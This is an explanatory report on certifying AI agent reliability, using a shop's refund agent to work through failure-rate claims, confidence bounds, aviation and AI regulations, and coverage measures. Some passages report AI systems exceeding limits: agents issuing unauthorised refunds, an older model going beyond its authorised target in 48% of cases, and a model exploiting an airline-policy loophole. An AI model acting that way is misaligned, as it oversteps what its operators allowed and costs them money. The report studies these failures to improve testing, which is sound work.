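# Test coverage and reliability standards for certifying AI system behaviour

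## What a certificate of AI behaviour claims

Certifying the behaviour of an AI system means stating, based on tests, that the system will behave acceptably in a described use. Aviation authorities do something similar for aircraft, and medicines agencies for drugs. The systems discussed here are mostly AI agents, programs in which a language model (an AI that produces text) also takes actions such as looking up an order, changing a booking or paying out money. An agent can handle a request correctly once and get the same request wrong later, even though nobody has changed anything. A certifier can therefore seldom promise that a failure will never happen, but can realistically promise a limit on how often it will.

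Suppose an online shop wants an agent to talk to its customers and issue refunds without human involvement. Before the agent goes live, somebody has to certify that it makes an unauthorised refund (one that the shop's written policy does not allow) in fewer than 1% of conversations. Unauthorised refunds are a realistic worry. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated customer-service work and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

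### The five parts of the claim

The shop's full claim would be that version 2.1 of the refund agent, when answering the shop's customers about their own orders, makes an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1% of conversations, and that the tests support this at 95% confidence. This claim specifies a failure, a maximum rate, an intended use, a system version and a confidence level. Published claims often lack one of the five, and then usually either nobody can check the number or it describes something other than what the buyer had in mind.

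A certificate that states a failure rate has to define what counts as a failure. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" (a false or misleading output) per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. According to a summary of the settlement by the law firm Troutman (2024), whenever Pieces advertises such a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. Without this disclosure, a hospital cannot tell whether a wrong dose in a patient summary counts as severe.

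For refunds, the definition can come from a written policy if the policy is specific enough. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, illustrate the detail needed. After a cancelled flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger only if the customer complains, the agent has confirmed the facts, and the customer has silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. A program can check most of these conditions. But even a precise definition covers only the failure it describes. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the shop's claim, so wrongly refused refunds need a separate claim.

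Without a stated maximum failure rate, testing can estimate how often a system fails but cannot establish whether that rate is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find that none of the major regulatory frameworks for AI, including the EU AI Act, puts a figure on acceptable risk. Aviation standards do, limiting the probability of failure to one in a billion per hour for safety-critical functions such as flight control. Engineers cannot derive such a figure from the system. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. They want a public authority to set the rate, and the range of inputs it applies to, before anyone runs a test. Setting the rate first matters because a developer who has already seen a result of 0.94% will find it easy to believe that 1% was always the acceptable level.

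A claim that omits the intended use is harder to spot because it still looks complete. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate "across all types of text", according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, close to what guessing would achieve on an even mix of human and machine writing. It alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic text. An accuracy figure for student essays is of little use to someone checking blog posts. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

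The system version includes more than the model's name. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model: 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it keeps in memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with a 7.8% score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the harness that gave Astra 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. These scores measure skill rather than failure rates, but there is no obvious reason why such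 settings would not affect refund errors too.

So the shop's "version 2.1" has to specify the model, its instructions, its tools, the harness and the settings, because a change to any of them puts the old results in doubt. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a formal scheme for agent safety in which the certifier has to estimate the failure probabilities again from fresh runs after the model is updated or replaced.

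The certificate also states a confidence level, because nobody can test every possible conversation and a certifier must infer the overall rate from a sample. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, describes the usual procedure. The tester draws prompts at random and independently from a described distribution, counts the acceptable responses, and computes an interval that should contain the true rate. A safety claim relies on the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the stated level. If a tester repeated the test many times at 95% confidence, the bound would fall below the true failure rate in at most about one repetition in twenty.

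OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test for this behaviour, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. Thirty thousand runs without a failure would nearly rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, but thirty would not. Even a correctly calculated bound on the failure rate accounts only for sampling error. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which discusses certificates for agents that attempt multi-step tasks, warns against reading them as unconditional safety claims because they rest on assumptions that audits do not test, including assumptions about how test results carry over to real use.

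### Who decides

The developer usually signs the certificate, as part of an internal release decision. The same company then chooses which failure to test for, sets the acceptable rate, runs the tests and interprets the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends running automated tests on every change to the agent or its model as a first line of defence. Internal testing is quick, and the developer knows the system best, but it also has the most to gain from a pass.

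*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, uses a 1937 case to show what an internal decision can miss. The American drug firm S.E. Massengill sent out 633 crates of a new liquid medicine after its control laboratory had approved the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained an ingredient of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The laboratory had not tested for toxicity, and its flavour tests, however good, were not designed to detect it.

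An outside auditor checks the applicant's work, but relies largely on what the applicant provides. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX. The applicant carries out the initial risk assessment and the certifier verifies it. One of the scheme's objectives asks the applicant to define performance metrics and justify the choice. Forster and colleagues collected 95 technical methods for such assessments because, they say, regulations and standards do not make clear which methods and metrics to use. The auditor can reject a weak justification, but the applicant, who wants to pass, first chooses what to measure.

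A regulator can write the requirements for an AI model as well as forbid its sale. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme like this, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft types. The regulator would list the requirements for a given model, the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one, and the model would stay off the market until the results satisfied the list. The developer would no longer choose which failure to test for or what rate to claim, but the scheme depends on the regulator knowing what to require. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them among the main obstacles.

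For a refund agent, the shop may well be the only party that decides what counts as a failure and what failure rate is acceptable. Its claim can be as precise as a regulator's, but no one is in a position to object if the shop chose that definition, or the 1% limit, for its own convenience.

### Where pass/fail testing strains

A conventional software test feeds a program a known input and compares the output with a known answer. A program that passes today should pass tomorrow, and a failure points to a bug. This approach suits agents built on language models poorly, partly because their outputs vary. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, fixes the simulated customer's instructions and the database, but random variation in how the customer and the agent word their messages can still change the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times with the temperature, the setting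 that governs random word choice, at zero wherever the model allowed it. Success on a given task still varied from run to run in every model. They point to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and server load.

Saying that an agent can do a task is a different claim from saying that it does the task every time. *τ-bench* uses a separate measure for each. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a tool whose user can pick the best of several attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Pass^k is closer to the concern of a shop whose agent handles refunds, because each customer's request gets one attempt and the shop has to live with the result of every attempt.

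Inputs are also open-ended, because customers can phrase a request any way they like. A test of one phrasing is weak evidence about how a model will respond to another. Rabanser and colleagues found that models handled broken tools and timeouts well, but many had trouble with reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Levy and Perl cite earlier work in which small changes in the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

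A certificate's meaning also depends on what counts as correct. Anthropic's guide sensibly recommends that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict. Many tasks don't meet this standard. In one τ²-Bench flight booking, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test recorded a failure. An airline might agree with that result, but the customer surely would not. Using another language model as the judge makes verdicts cheaper but not obviously sounder, and Rabanser and colleagues list their own use of such a judge among the limitations of their study.

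### Terms

These terms have fixed meanings in what follows. The instances all concern the refund agent.

| Term | Meaning | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One test situation with a defined start, task and standard for passing | A customer asks for her money back 45 days after delivery; the policy allows 30 |
| Run | One execution of one scenario | The agent's third conversation with that customer |
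| Grader | The program, model or person that decides whether a run passed | A script compares the refunds in the payment records with the policy |
| Coverage | The share of a stated list of conditions, requirements or hazards that the scenarios exercise | The policy has 20 clauses and the scenarios touch 15 of them: 75% |
| Flaky test | A test that passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody deliberately changed anything | The agent refuses the late refund four times and grants it once |
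| Missing result | A planned run that yielded no valid verdict | The payment simulator crashes halfway through the conversation |
| Faulty test | A test whose task, answer key or grader is wrong, so that its verdict misleads | The answer key still has a 14-day limit, so the grader fails a correct refund on day 20 |
| False pass | An unsafe system that the release rule lets through | An agent with a true failure rate of 3% gets lucky in testing and goes live |
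| False block | A safe system that the release rule stops | An agent with a true rate of 0.2% has an unlucky week and stays on the shelf |

The release rule in the last two rows is the rule, fixed before testing, that determines which results block a release.

A flaky test of an agent is not necessarily a bad test, because the variation may be the behaviour that the certificate is about. But some widely used benchmarks do contain faulty tests. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991… rejected the answer 96.12. After an Anthropic researcher had the faults fixed and the model ran in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, even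 the revised τ-bench contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single correct answer.

### The refund agent's results

The shop samples 200 scenarios from the conversations it expects and runs each five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The payment simulator crashes on every run of eight scenarios, so 40 runs yield no valid result. Of the 960 valid runs, 9 end in an unauthorised refund.

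| Outcome | Scenarios | Planned runs | Valid runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every run | 186 | 930 | 930 | 0 |
| Failed once | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Failed four times | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| No valid result | 8 | 40 | 0 | unknown |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 | 960 | 9 |

The observed failure rate is 9 out of 960, or 0.94%, and the claim is "fewer than 1%". The product manager will probably want to sign the certificate. A more cautious colleague might ask what the agent would have done in the 40 lost runs, and how to treat a request that it gets wrong four times out of five. She might also doubt that 960 runs are enough to distinguish a true rate just under 1% from one just over it.

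## What current laws and standards ask of tests

No law will settle the disagreement between the product manager and the cautious colleague. The most detailed rules on testing come from aviation, road vehicles and medical devices, where faulty software can kill people. General rules for AI are newer and looser. Anyone signing a certificate will want to know whether a rule requires a certain level of test coverage, whether it sets a maximum failure rate, how to handle failed and missing tests, and which changes to the system require new tests.

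### The main schemes

Makers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that aviation authorities accept as one way of meeting the law. Engineers using it trace every piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the numbers inside a trained neural network. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has published a concept paper on machine learning, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and has proposed formal specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply those specifications to the separate fields of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. An industry standard, ED-324, has a target date of December 2026, according to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). Regulators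 will probably recognise that standard too, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on AI hardware.

For cars, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is Regulation No. 185, according to the amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The official guidance on interpreting it was still a draft that summer, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Car makers also use voluntary standards. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, ISO 34502 covers testing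 by scenario, and UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the maker will test them.

The EU's AI Act requires testing of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. An agent that only handles refunds is probably not high-risk. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the harmonised standards, which give developers a recognised way to comply, were late. A separate, voluntary EU code of practice covers general-purpose models and includes a safety chapter for the most capable ones.

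Other guidance is more practical. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a voluntary US draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, in August. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the EU, built on AI 800-2 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which it wrote for outside evaluators. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Test for specified behaviour* contains mandatory criteria for Australian government agencies. The ISO/IEC 42119 series describes methods for testing AI but lets users decide what result is acceptable.

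| Scheme | Must tests show coverage? | Maximum failure rate? | Failed or missing tests | What calls for retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Yes, of requirements and, at higher levels, of code | None for software | Explain discrepancies; close coverage gaps | Any change, as far as an impact analysis shows its effects |
| EASA concept paper | Yes, of requirements and operating conditions | No general figure; results feed the safety assessment | Explain divergences; rework may require a new test set | Retraining, converting or compressing the model |
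| ISO 21448 | Yes, by argument about known and unknown dangerous scenarios | Maker sets the criterion | Improve the function or restrict its use | A change to the function |
| UL 4600 | Yes, by argument in the safety case | Maker chooses and justifies | Resolve in the safety case | A change that affects the safety case |
| UN Regulation 185 | Through the safety case | No single figure | Little reliance on strict pass/fail tests | Safety management and monitoring continue in service |
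| FDA change plan | No general measure | Maker proposes, FDA reviews | An update that misses its criteria falls outside the plan | A change outside the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No set measure | Provider sets thresholds in advance | Keep test logs and signed reports | A "substantial modification" |
| EU code of practice | No set measure; tests must be valid and reproducible | Developer sets its own risk criteria | No set rule for repeats | A change that undermines the risk assessment |
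| NAAIMES guidance | Consider coverage of relevant tasks | None | Document faults; decide whether to rerun | No trigger; record the version and settings |
| Australian criteria from the Digital Transformation Agency | People check tests for completeness | Agency sets the metrics | No rule | No trigger; log system changes |

### Coverage of code, requirements and conditions

DO-178C is unusual in specifying how much of the program the tests must run. The requirement depends on how much harm a failure could do to the aircraft. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, so every decision must come out both true and false. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. *Automated Unit Test Case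 Generation* (2025) summarises MC/DC more loosely as testing every factor that contributes to a choice.

Suppose the shop had a conventional program that paid a refund if the request came within 30 days and the item was either unopened or faulty. A single approved refund would run the payment instruction and so could satisfy statement coverage. Decision coverage would also need a refusal. MC/DC would take four tests:

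| Within 30 days? | Unopened? | Faulty? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the date, so they show that the date matters. In the same way, the first and third rows show that it matters whether the item is unopened, and the last two show that the fault matters. Three conditions make eight combinations, but MC/DC needs only four. For a decision with *n* independent conditions, the minimum is usually *n* + 1 tests, while the number of combinations doubles with each new condition.

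A language model has no line of code that contains the refund decision. The program that runs it does much the same arithmetic whatever the customer types, so one conversation can exercise most of the code without showing how the model handles late requests. But if the shop adds an ordinary program to the payment tool to block refunds after 30 days, it can test that program to the aviation standard.

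Requirements coverage is easier to apply to agents. Under DO-178C, Zietsman explains, every requirement must be traceable to a test, and every piece of code to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. If the shop's scenarios covered only 15 of the policy's 20 clauses, a reviewer applying the first half of this rule would ask for tests of the other five.

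EASA keeps requirements coverage for machine learning and adds coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The ODD resembles the intended use in a certification claim. The applicant should check that the model's output stays stable under small disturbances across the whole ODD, including edge cases. Separate tests should cover adverse conditions, inputs from outside the ODD and inputs chosen to mislead the model.

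How much of the domain tests must cover is still an open question. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, point out that EASA asks for "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" without determining that level. They note that the check in an earlier case study by EASA and Collins Aerospace consisted of looking at how the examples were distributed. Their own, much stricter method divides each measurable condition into ranges and requires at least one executed scenario in every relevant combination of ranges, though even that would not prove correct behaviour. The method leaves out categories that have no natural order, which include many conditions of a refund conversation, such as the reason for a return. The shop would need to adapt it before claiming complete coverage.

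### Who sets the acceptable level

Even aviation, the field with the clearest numerical limit on failures, regulates its software largely by process. Its limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a function of the aircraft. DO-178C doesn't turn that limit into a failure rate for software, because no practical amount of testing could demonstrate a rate that low. Instead, it requires more rigorous work on software whose failure would be more dangerous.

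The new UN regulation does the same for driverless vehicles. In a UN session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Similarly, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, finds no single performance metric in a parallel UN text. That text does require testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

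This flexibility makes sense because the regulation covers everything from small four-wheelers to heavy lorries, and one pass mark would hardly suit them all. The drawback is that two manufacturers can win approval with different levels of risk if each has a persuasive argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases, consider a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" too vague for evidence to support directly. They would break it down into smaller claims until evidence bears on each one, and list reasons for doubt, such as insufficient test coverage. The shop's 1% limit could be one of these smaller claims, but somebody would still have to choose the number.

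Among the general AI rules, the AI Act comes closest to requiring a number. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider, so one provider could set a limit of 1% and another 5%, as long as each limit is appropriate. Levy and Perl want a public authority to fill this gap.

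The EU code of practice regulates the quality of the test more than its result. NAAIMES notes that the code's third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. A test can meet all three requirements even if it shows that the model fails half the time. The Australian criteria are also procedural. The Digital Transformation Agency tells government agencies to have people verify the completeness of the tests and to test against metrics defined beforehand, but it sets no required level of completeness or performance.

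Newer rules for developers of the most capable models rely on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Unless the rule or the developer specifies a failure and its maximum allowed rate, an audit can confirm only that staff followed a procedure.

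### Failed and missing results

Under DO-178C, developers must explain any difference between a test's expected and actual results. They must also resolve each gap in code coverage by adding a missing test, completing a requirement, removing code that should not be there, or explaining why the code cannot run in service. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep test logs and signed, dated reports in their technical documentation, so a reviewer can at least look for failures that a summary omitted.

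The advice from NAAIMES is more relevant to the shop's problem. Evaluators who discover a fault in the test should document it, assess whether to rerun the affected part and record what they did. They should also label each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. For the eight scenarios in which the payment simulator crashed, the shop would have to keep the crash logs and give a reason for repeating the runs or leaving them out. But the guidance has no rule for choosing between those options, and none of the schemes in the table has a rule for whether the 40 lost runs count as failures.

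EASA warns that if developers rework the data or the training after seeing test results, the old test set may no longer be valid, and they may need a new, independent one. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions to fix the request the agent got wrong four times out of five, and then repeats the same 200 scenarios, it will partly be measuring how well it fixed a known problem. NAAIMES recommends keeping the items used for adjustment separate from those used for the final result. It suggests 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final evaluation as a starting point, but stresses that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

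On a strict reading, though, the shop's claim falls outside this guidance. NAAIMES excludes evaluations of agents, evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. According to NAAIMES, many of its practices are still useful for agents, and for the rest it points to other sources, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues. Princeton University researchers also sent NIST their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

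### Changes that force retesting

Zietsman describes three cases for a tool that has already been approved under DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools that engineers use during certification. The shop's nearest equivalent to such a tool is the script that grades refunds. If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings all stay the same, the old approval still holds. If only the surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant needs a new approval, but an analysis of the change can limit how much work to repeat. Even a one-line edit to the script requires new evidence if it alters what counts as an unauthorised refund, though a complete redesign of the report's layout may not.

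In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on an altered line. But a new sentence in an agent's instructions could affect any conversation, including those on other subjects, so the shop has a weaker basis for repeating only part of the test after such a change.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model appears to be the same. EASA wants applicants to assess pruning (removing parts of a model) and quantisation (storing its numbers less precisely), since either can alter behaviour. Applicants must also verify that a trained model keeps its required properties when they convert it for the hardware that will run it. A shop that rents a model may not learn of such steps. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and that overall scores may not reveal a provider's change of configuration.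 Naming "version 2.1" on the certificate therefore gives little protection if the supplier can alter part of that version without telling the shop.

A plan written in advance can make frequent updates manageable. Under the FDA's scheme, as Zietsman summarises it, a manufacturer defines the permitted types of change and the performance specifications that would trigger a new submission. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment. The shop could write its own plan without a regulator. The plan might require the full set of scenarios after a change of model, new scenarios after a change to the refund policy, and no new tests after a change to the colour of the chat window.

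Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework, also proposes that an agent's written instructions state when they expire and who must review them. This would stop an old result from passing as a current one, though it would not make the agent more reliable. The shop could state that the certificate for version 2.1 expires when anyone changes the model, the refund policy or the payment tool, or after six months even if nothing changes.

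## Choosing test scenarios and measuring what they cover

The shop's scenarios touch 15 of the 20 clauses in its refund policy, or 75%. They probably also run nearly all the code around the model, but they include only a tiny fraction of the ways a customer could word a request. A tester could truthfully report any of these proportions as "coverage", so readers can't interpret the percentage unless they know what it is a percentage of.

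### Choosing the list

Requirements are the easiest to list, because the shop has already written them down, and the aviation standards also ask for this kind of coverage. The tester must then decide when a clause counts as covered. A correct refund on day 10 doesn't show whether the agent respects the 30-day limit, so a strict tester would borrow the logic of MC/DC and count a clause as covered only if the right outcome of at least one scenario depends on it.

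The shop should also wait until after the runs to count the clauses covered. If the eight scenarios lost to the simulator crashes were the only ones that tested two of the clauses, the shop has evidence on 13 clauses and its coverage drops to 65%.

A policy covers only what the shop thought to regulate. Customers also write in other languages, ask about three orders at once, or come back to a conversation after two days. No document lists these conditions of use, so the shop would have to compile them from old conversations.

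Writing a list of known hazards means starting from a harm and working back to what could cause it. For example, a customer might invent a promise from a manager, or the payment tool might time out after paying, so that the agent pays again. The list is limited by the experience of the people who write it, but it focuses testing on the places where the shop would lose money, which a list of clauses doesn't do.

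### Combinations of conditions

An agent may handle late requests and gift cards correctly when they occur separately but fail when a late request involves a gift card. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as conditions are added. Four conditions with three values each already make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

Pairwise testing settles for less. Every value of each condition has to appear together with every value of each other condition in at least one test. For the shop's 81 combinations, nine tests are enough:

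| Test | Day of request | Item | Payment | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Unopened | Card | Calm |
| 2 | 10 | Opened | Gift card | Angry |
| 3 | 10 | Faulty | Instalments | Claims a promise |
| 4 | 30 | Unopened | Gift card | Claims a promise |
| 5 | 30 | Opened | Instalments | Calm |
| 6 | 30 | Faulty | Card | Angry |
| 7 | 45 | Unopened | Instalments | Angry |
| 8 | 45 | Opened | Card | Claims a promise |
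| 9 | 45 | Faulty | Gift card | Calm |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so the tests must cover 54 such combinations. Each test covers six of them, and the nine tests cover each one exactly once. The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly with the size of the grid. *Combinatorial Testing*, a book chapter, gives the example of 20 conditions with five values each, which have about 95 trillion combinations but need as few as 45 pairwise tests.

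However, pairwise tests can leave out larger combinations. No row of the table has an opened item, a gift card and a request on day 45. If the agent fails only on that combination, the shop can report 100% pairwise coverage and still miss the fault. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe free tools for building such larger sets. Their institutions, NIST and the University of Texas at Arlington, distribute the tools.

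How many conditions to test in combination depends on how many it usually takes to trigger a failure. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures and a pair of values another 30%. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. In a conversation with a language model, the wording, the order of the messages and everything said earlier can all affect the answer, so two or three conditions may not explain most failures there.

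The percentage also depends on how the tester divides the world into conditions. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of models that answer questions on images. Suppose the shop wants to vary the customer's tone and language, with three values each. If it treats them as two conditions, pairwise coverage requires each tone to be tested with each day of request, and each language with each day. If it treats them as one condition called "style", with nine values, every combination of tone and language has to be tested with every day of request, which takes at least 27 tests. Both test sets would count as "100% pairwise", though the second is three times the size of the first.

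Testers should remove impossible combinations before calculating the percentage covered. The worked example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has 36 combinations, of which 34 can occur. If the shop doesn't let customers buy gift cards in instalments, a missing test of that purchase should not count as a gap.

Passing tests on nine combinations does not by itself show that the system would pass on the other 72. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combination testing methods for neural networks have focused on varied inputs and coverage, and have not tried to predict how interacting conditions change the model's behaviour.

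### Code and neurons

Code coverage is of little use for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the network runs much the same code whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run all the code in each of 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware.

*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit in a network that turns incoming numbers into an output number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The ten inputs that ran all the code never activated more than 34% of the neurons, and in some image classifiers they activated only about 1%, so the measure could at least distinguish a small test set from a thorough one. However, it depended heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example network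 from a later paper, the same input gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

Researchers soon proposed many variants of neuron coverage, but results in *DeepXplore* itself hinted that higher coverage might not help testers find more faults. The program altered images until several networks disagreed about them. In three experiments, making it also raise neuron coverage produced more varied images but fewer disagreements, for example 776 instead of 871. *DeepXplore* reasonably explained that many of the extra disagreements found without the coverage goal were near copies with the same cause.

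*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the deliberate search for inputs that fool a network. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using a method that increases neuron coverage, and checked whether suites with higher coverage exposed more faults. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team stressed that this was correlation and that neuron coverage might still have uses, but advised against making it the goal when generating tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts another group's finding that retraining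 networks on coverage-driven tests raised coverage without a matching rise in the networks' quality.

Most of that work concerned images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, repeated the exercise on language models, from BERT to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They slightly altered input texts and separated the altered texts that caused errors from those that did not. If neuron coverage detected faults, the first group should have added much more coverage than the second, but the difference was 0.32%. Coverage did track the variety of the inputs, in 26 of 33 set-ups by one measure of variety and 30 by another. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more failures, though the paper gives the gain as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

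These models are smaller and older than the ones companies now deploy, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a certifier has little reason to ask for neuron coverage. It can show that a test set is repetitive, but a person could probably see that by reading the tests. A shop that rents its model from a supplier also can't look inside the model to measure it. Measures based on visible behaviour are more practical. The five coverage measures for agents in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) include the share of an agent's tools and decision paths that tests have used. *M³-Test* goes further and judges a test set by the failures it exposes.

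### Sampling from expected use and searching for hard cases

To support the 1% limit in its claim, the shop has to draw its scenarios at random from the conversations it expects, so that each kind of request appears about as often as it would in use. It could take them from last year's chats between customers and staff. The failure rate in the sample then estimates the failure rate in use, as long as next year's customers resemble last year's. They may not, because people who know they are talking to a machine might try things they would never try on an employee.

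Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. A situation that arises in one conversation in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 randomly chosen scenarios (0.999²⁰⁰). In a shop with 50,000 conversations a month, it would still arise about 50 times.

Testers can instead search for faults by writing requests that they expect the agent to get wrong, studying its failures and writing harder ones, or they can have a program do the same. A search finds faults far faster than sampling does, but it does not measure how often they occur. Starting from 2,000 ordinary pictures, *DeepXplore* found 1,969 altered ones on which one image classifier disagreed with its peers, but this does not mean that the classifier gets 98% of ordinary pictures wrong. A search that finds nothing does not establish a low failure rate either, since the testers may not have thought of the requests that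 would cause failures.

The shop needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately. Suppose it writes 20 scenarios in which customers try to trick the agent, runs each five times and sees 20 failures in 100 runs. Combined with the 9 failures in the 960 sampled runs, that makes 29 in 1,060, or 2.7%. If the testers had written 40 such scenarios and found failures at the same rate, the pooled figure would have been 49 in 1,160, or 4.2%, even though the agent was the same. Pooling therefore raises the reported failure rate when developers test more difficult cases, which gives them another reason to leave those cases out. Adding a thousand faultless runs about opening hours to the original sample would lower the rate from 0.94% to 0.46%, again with no change in the agent.

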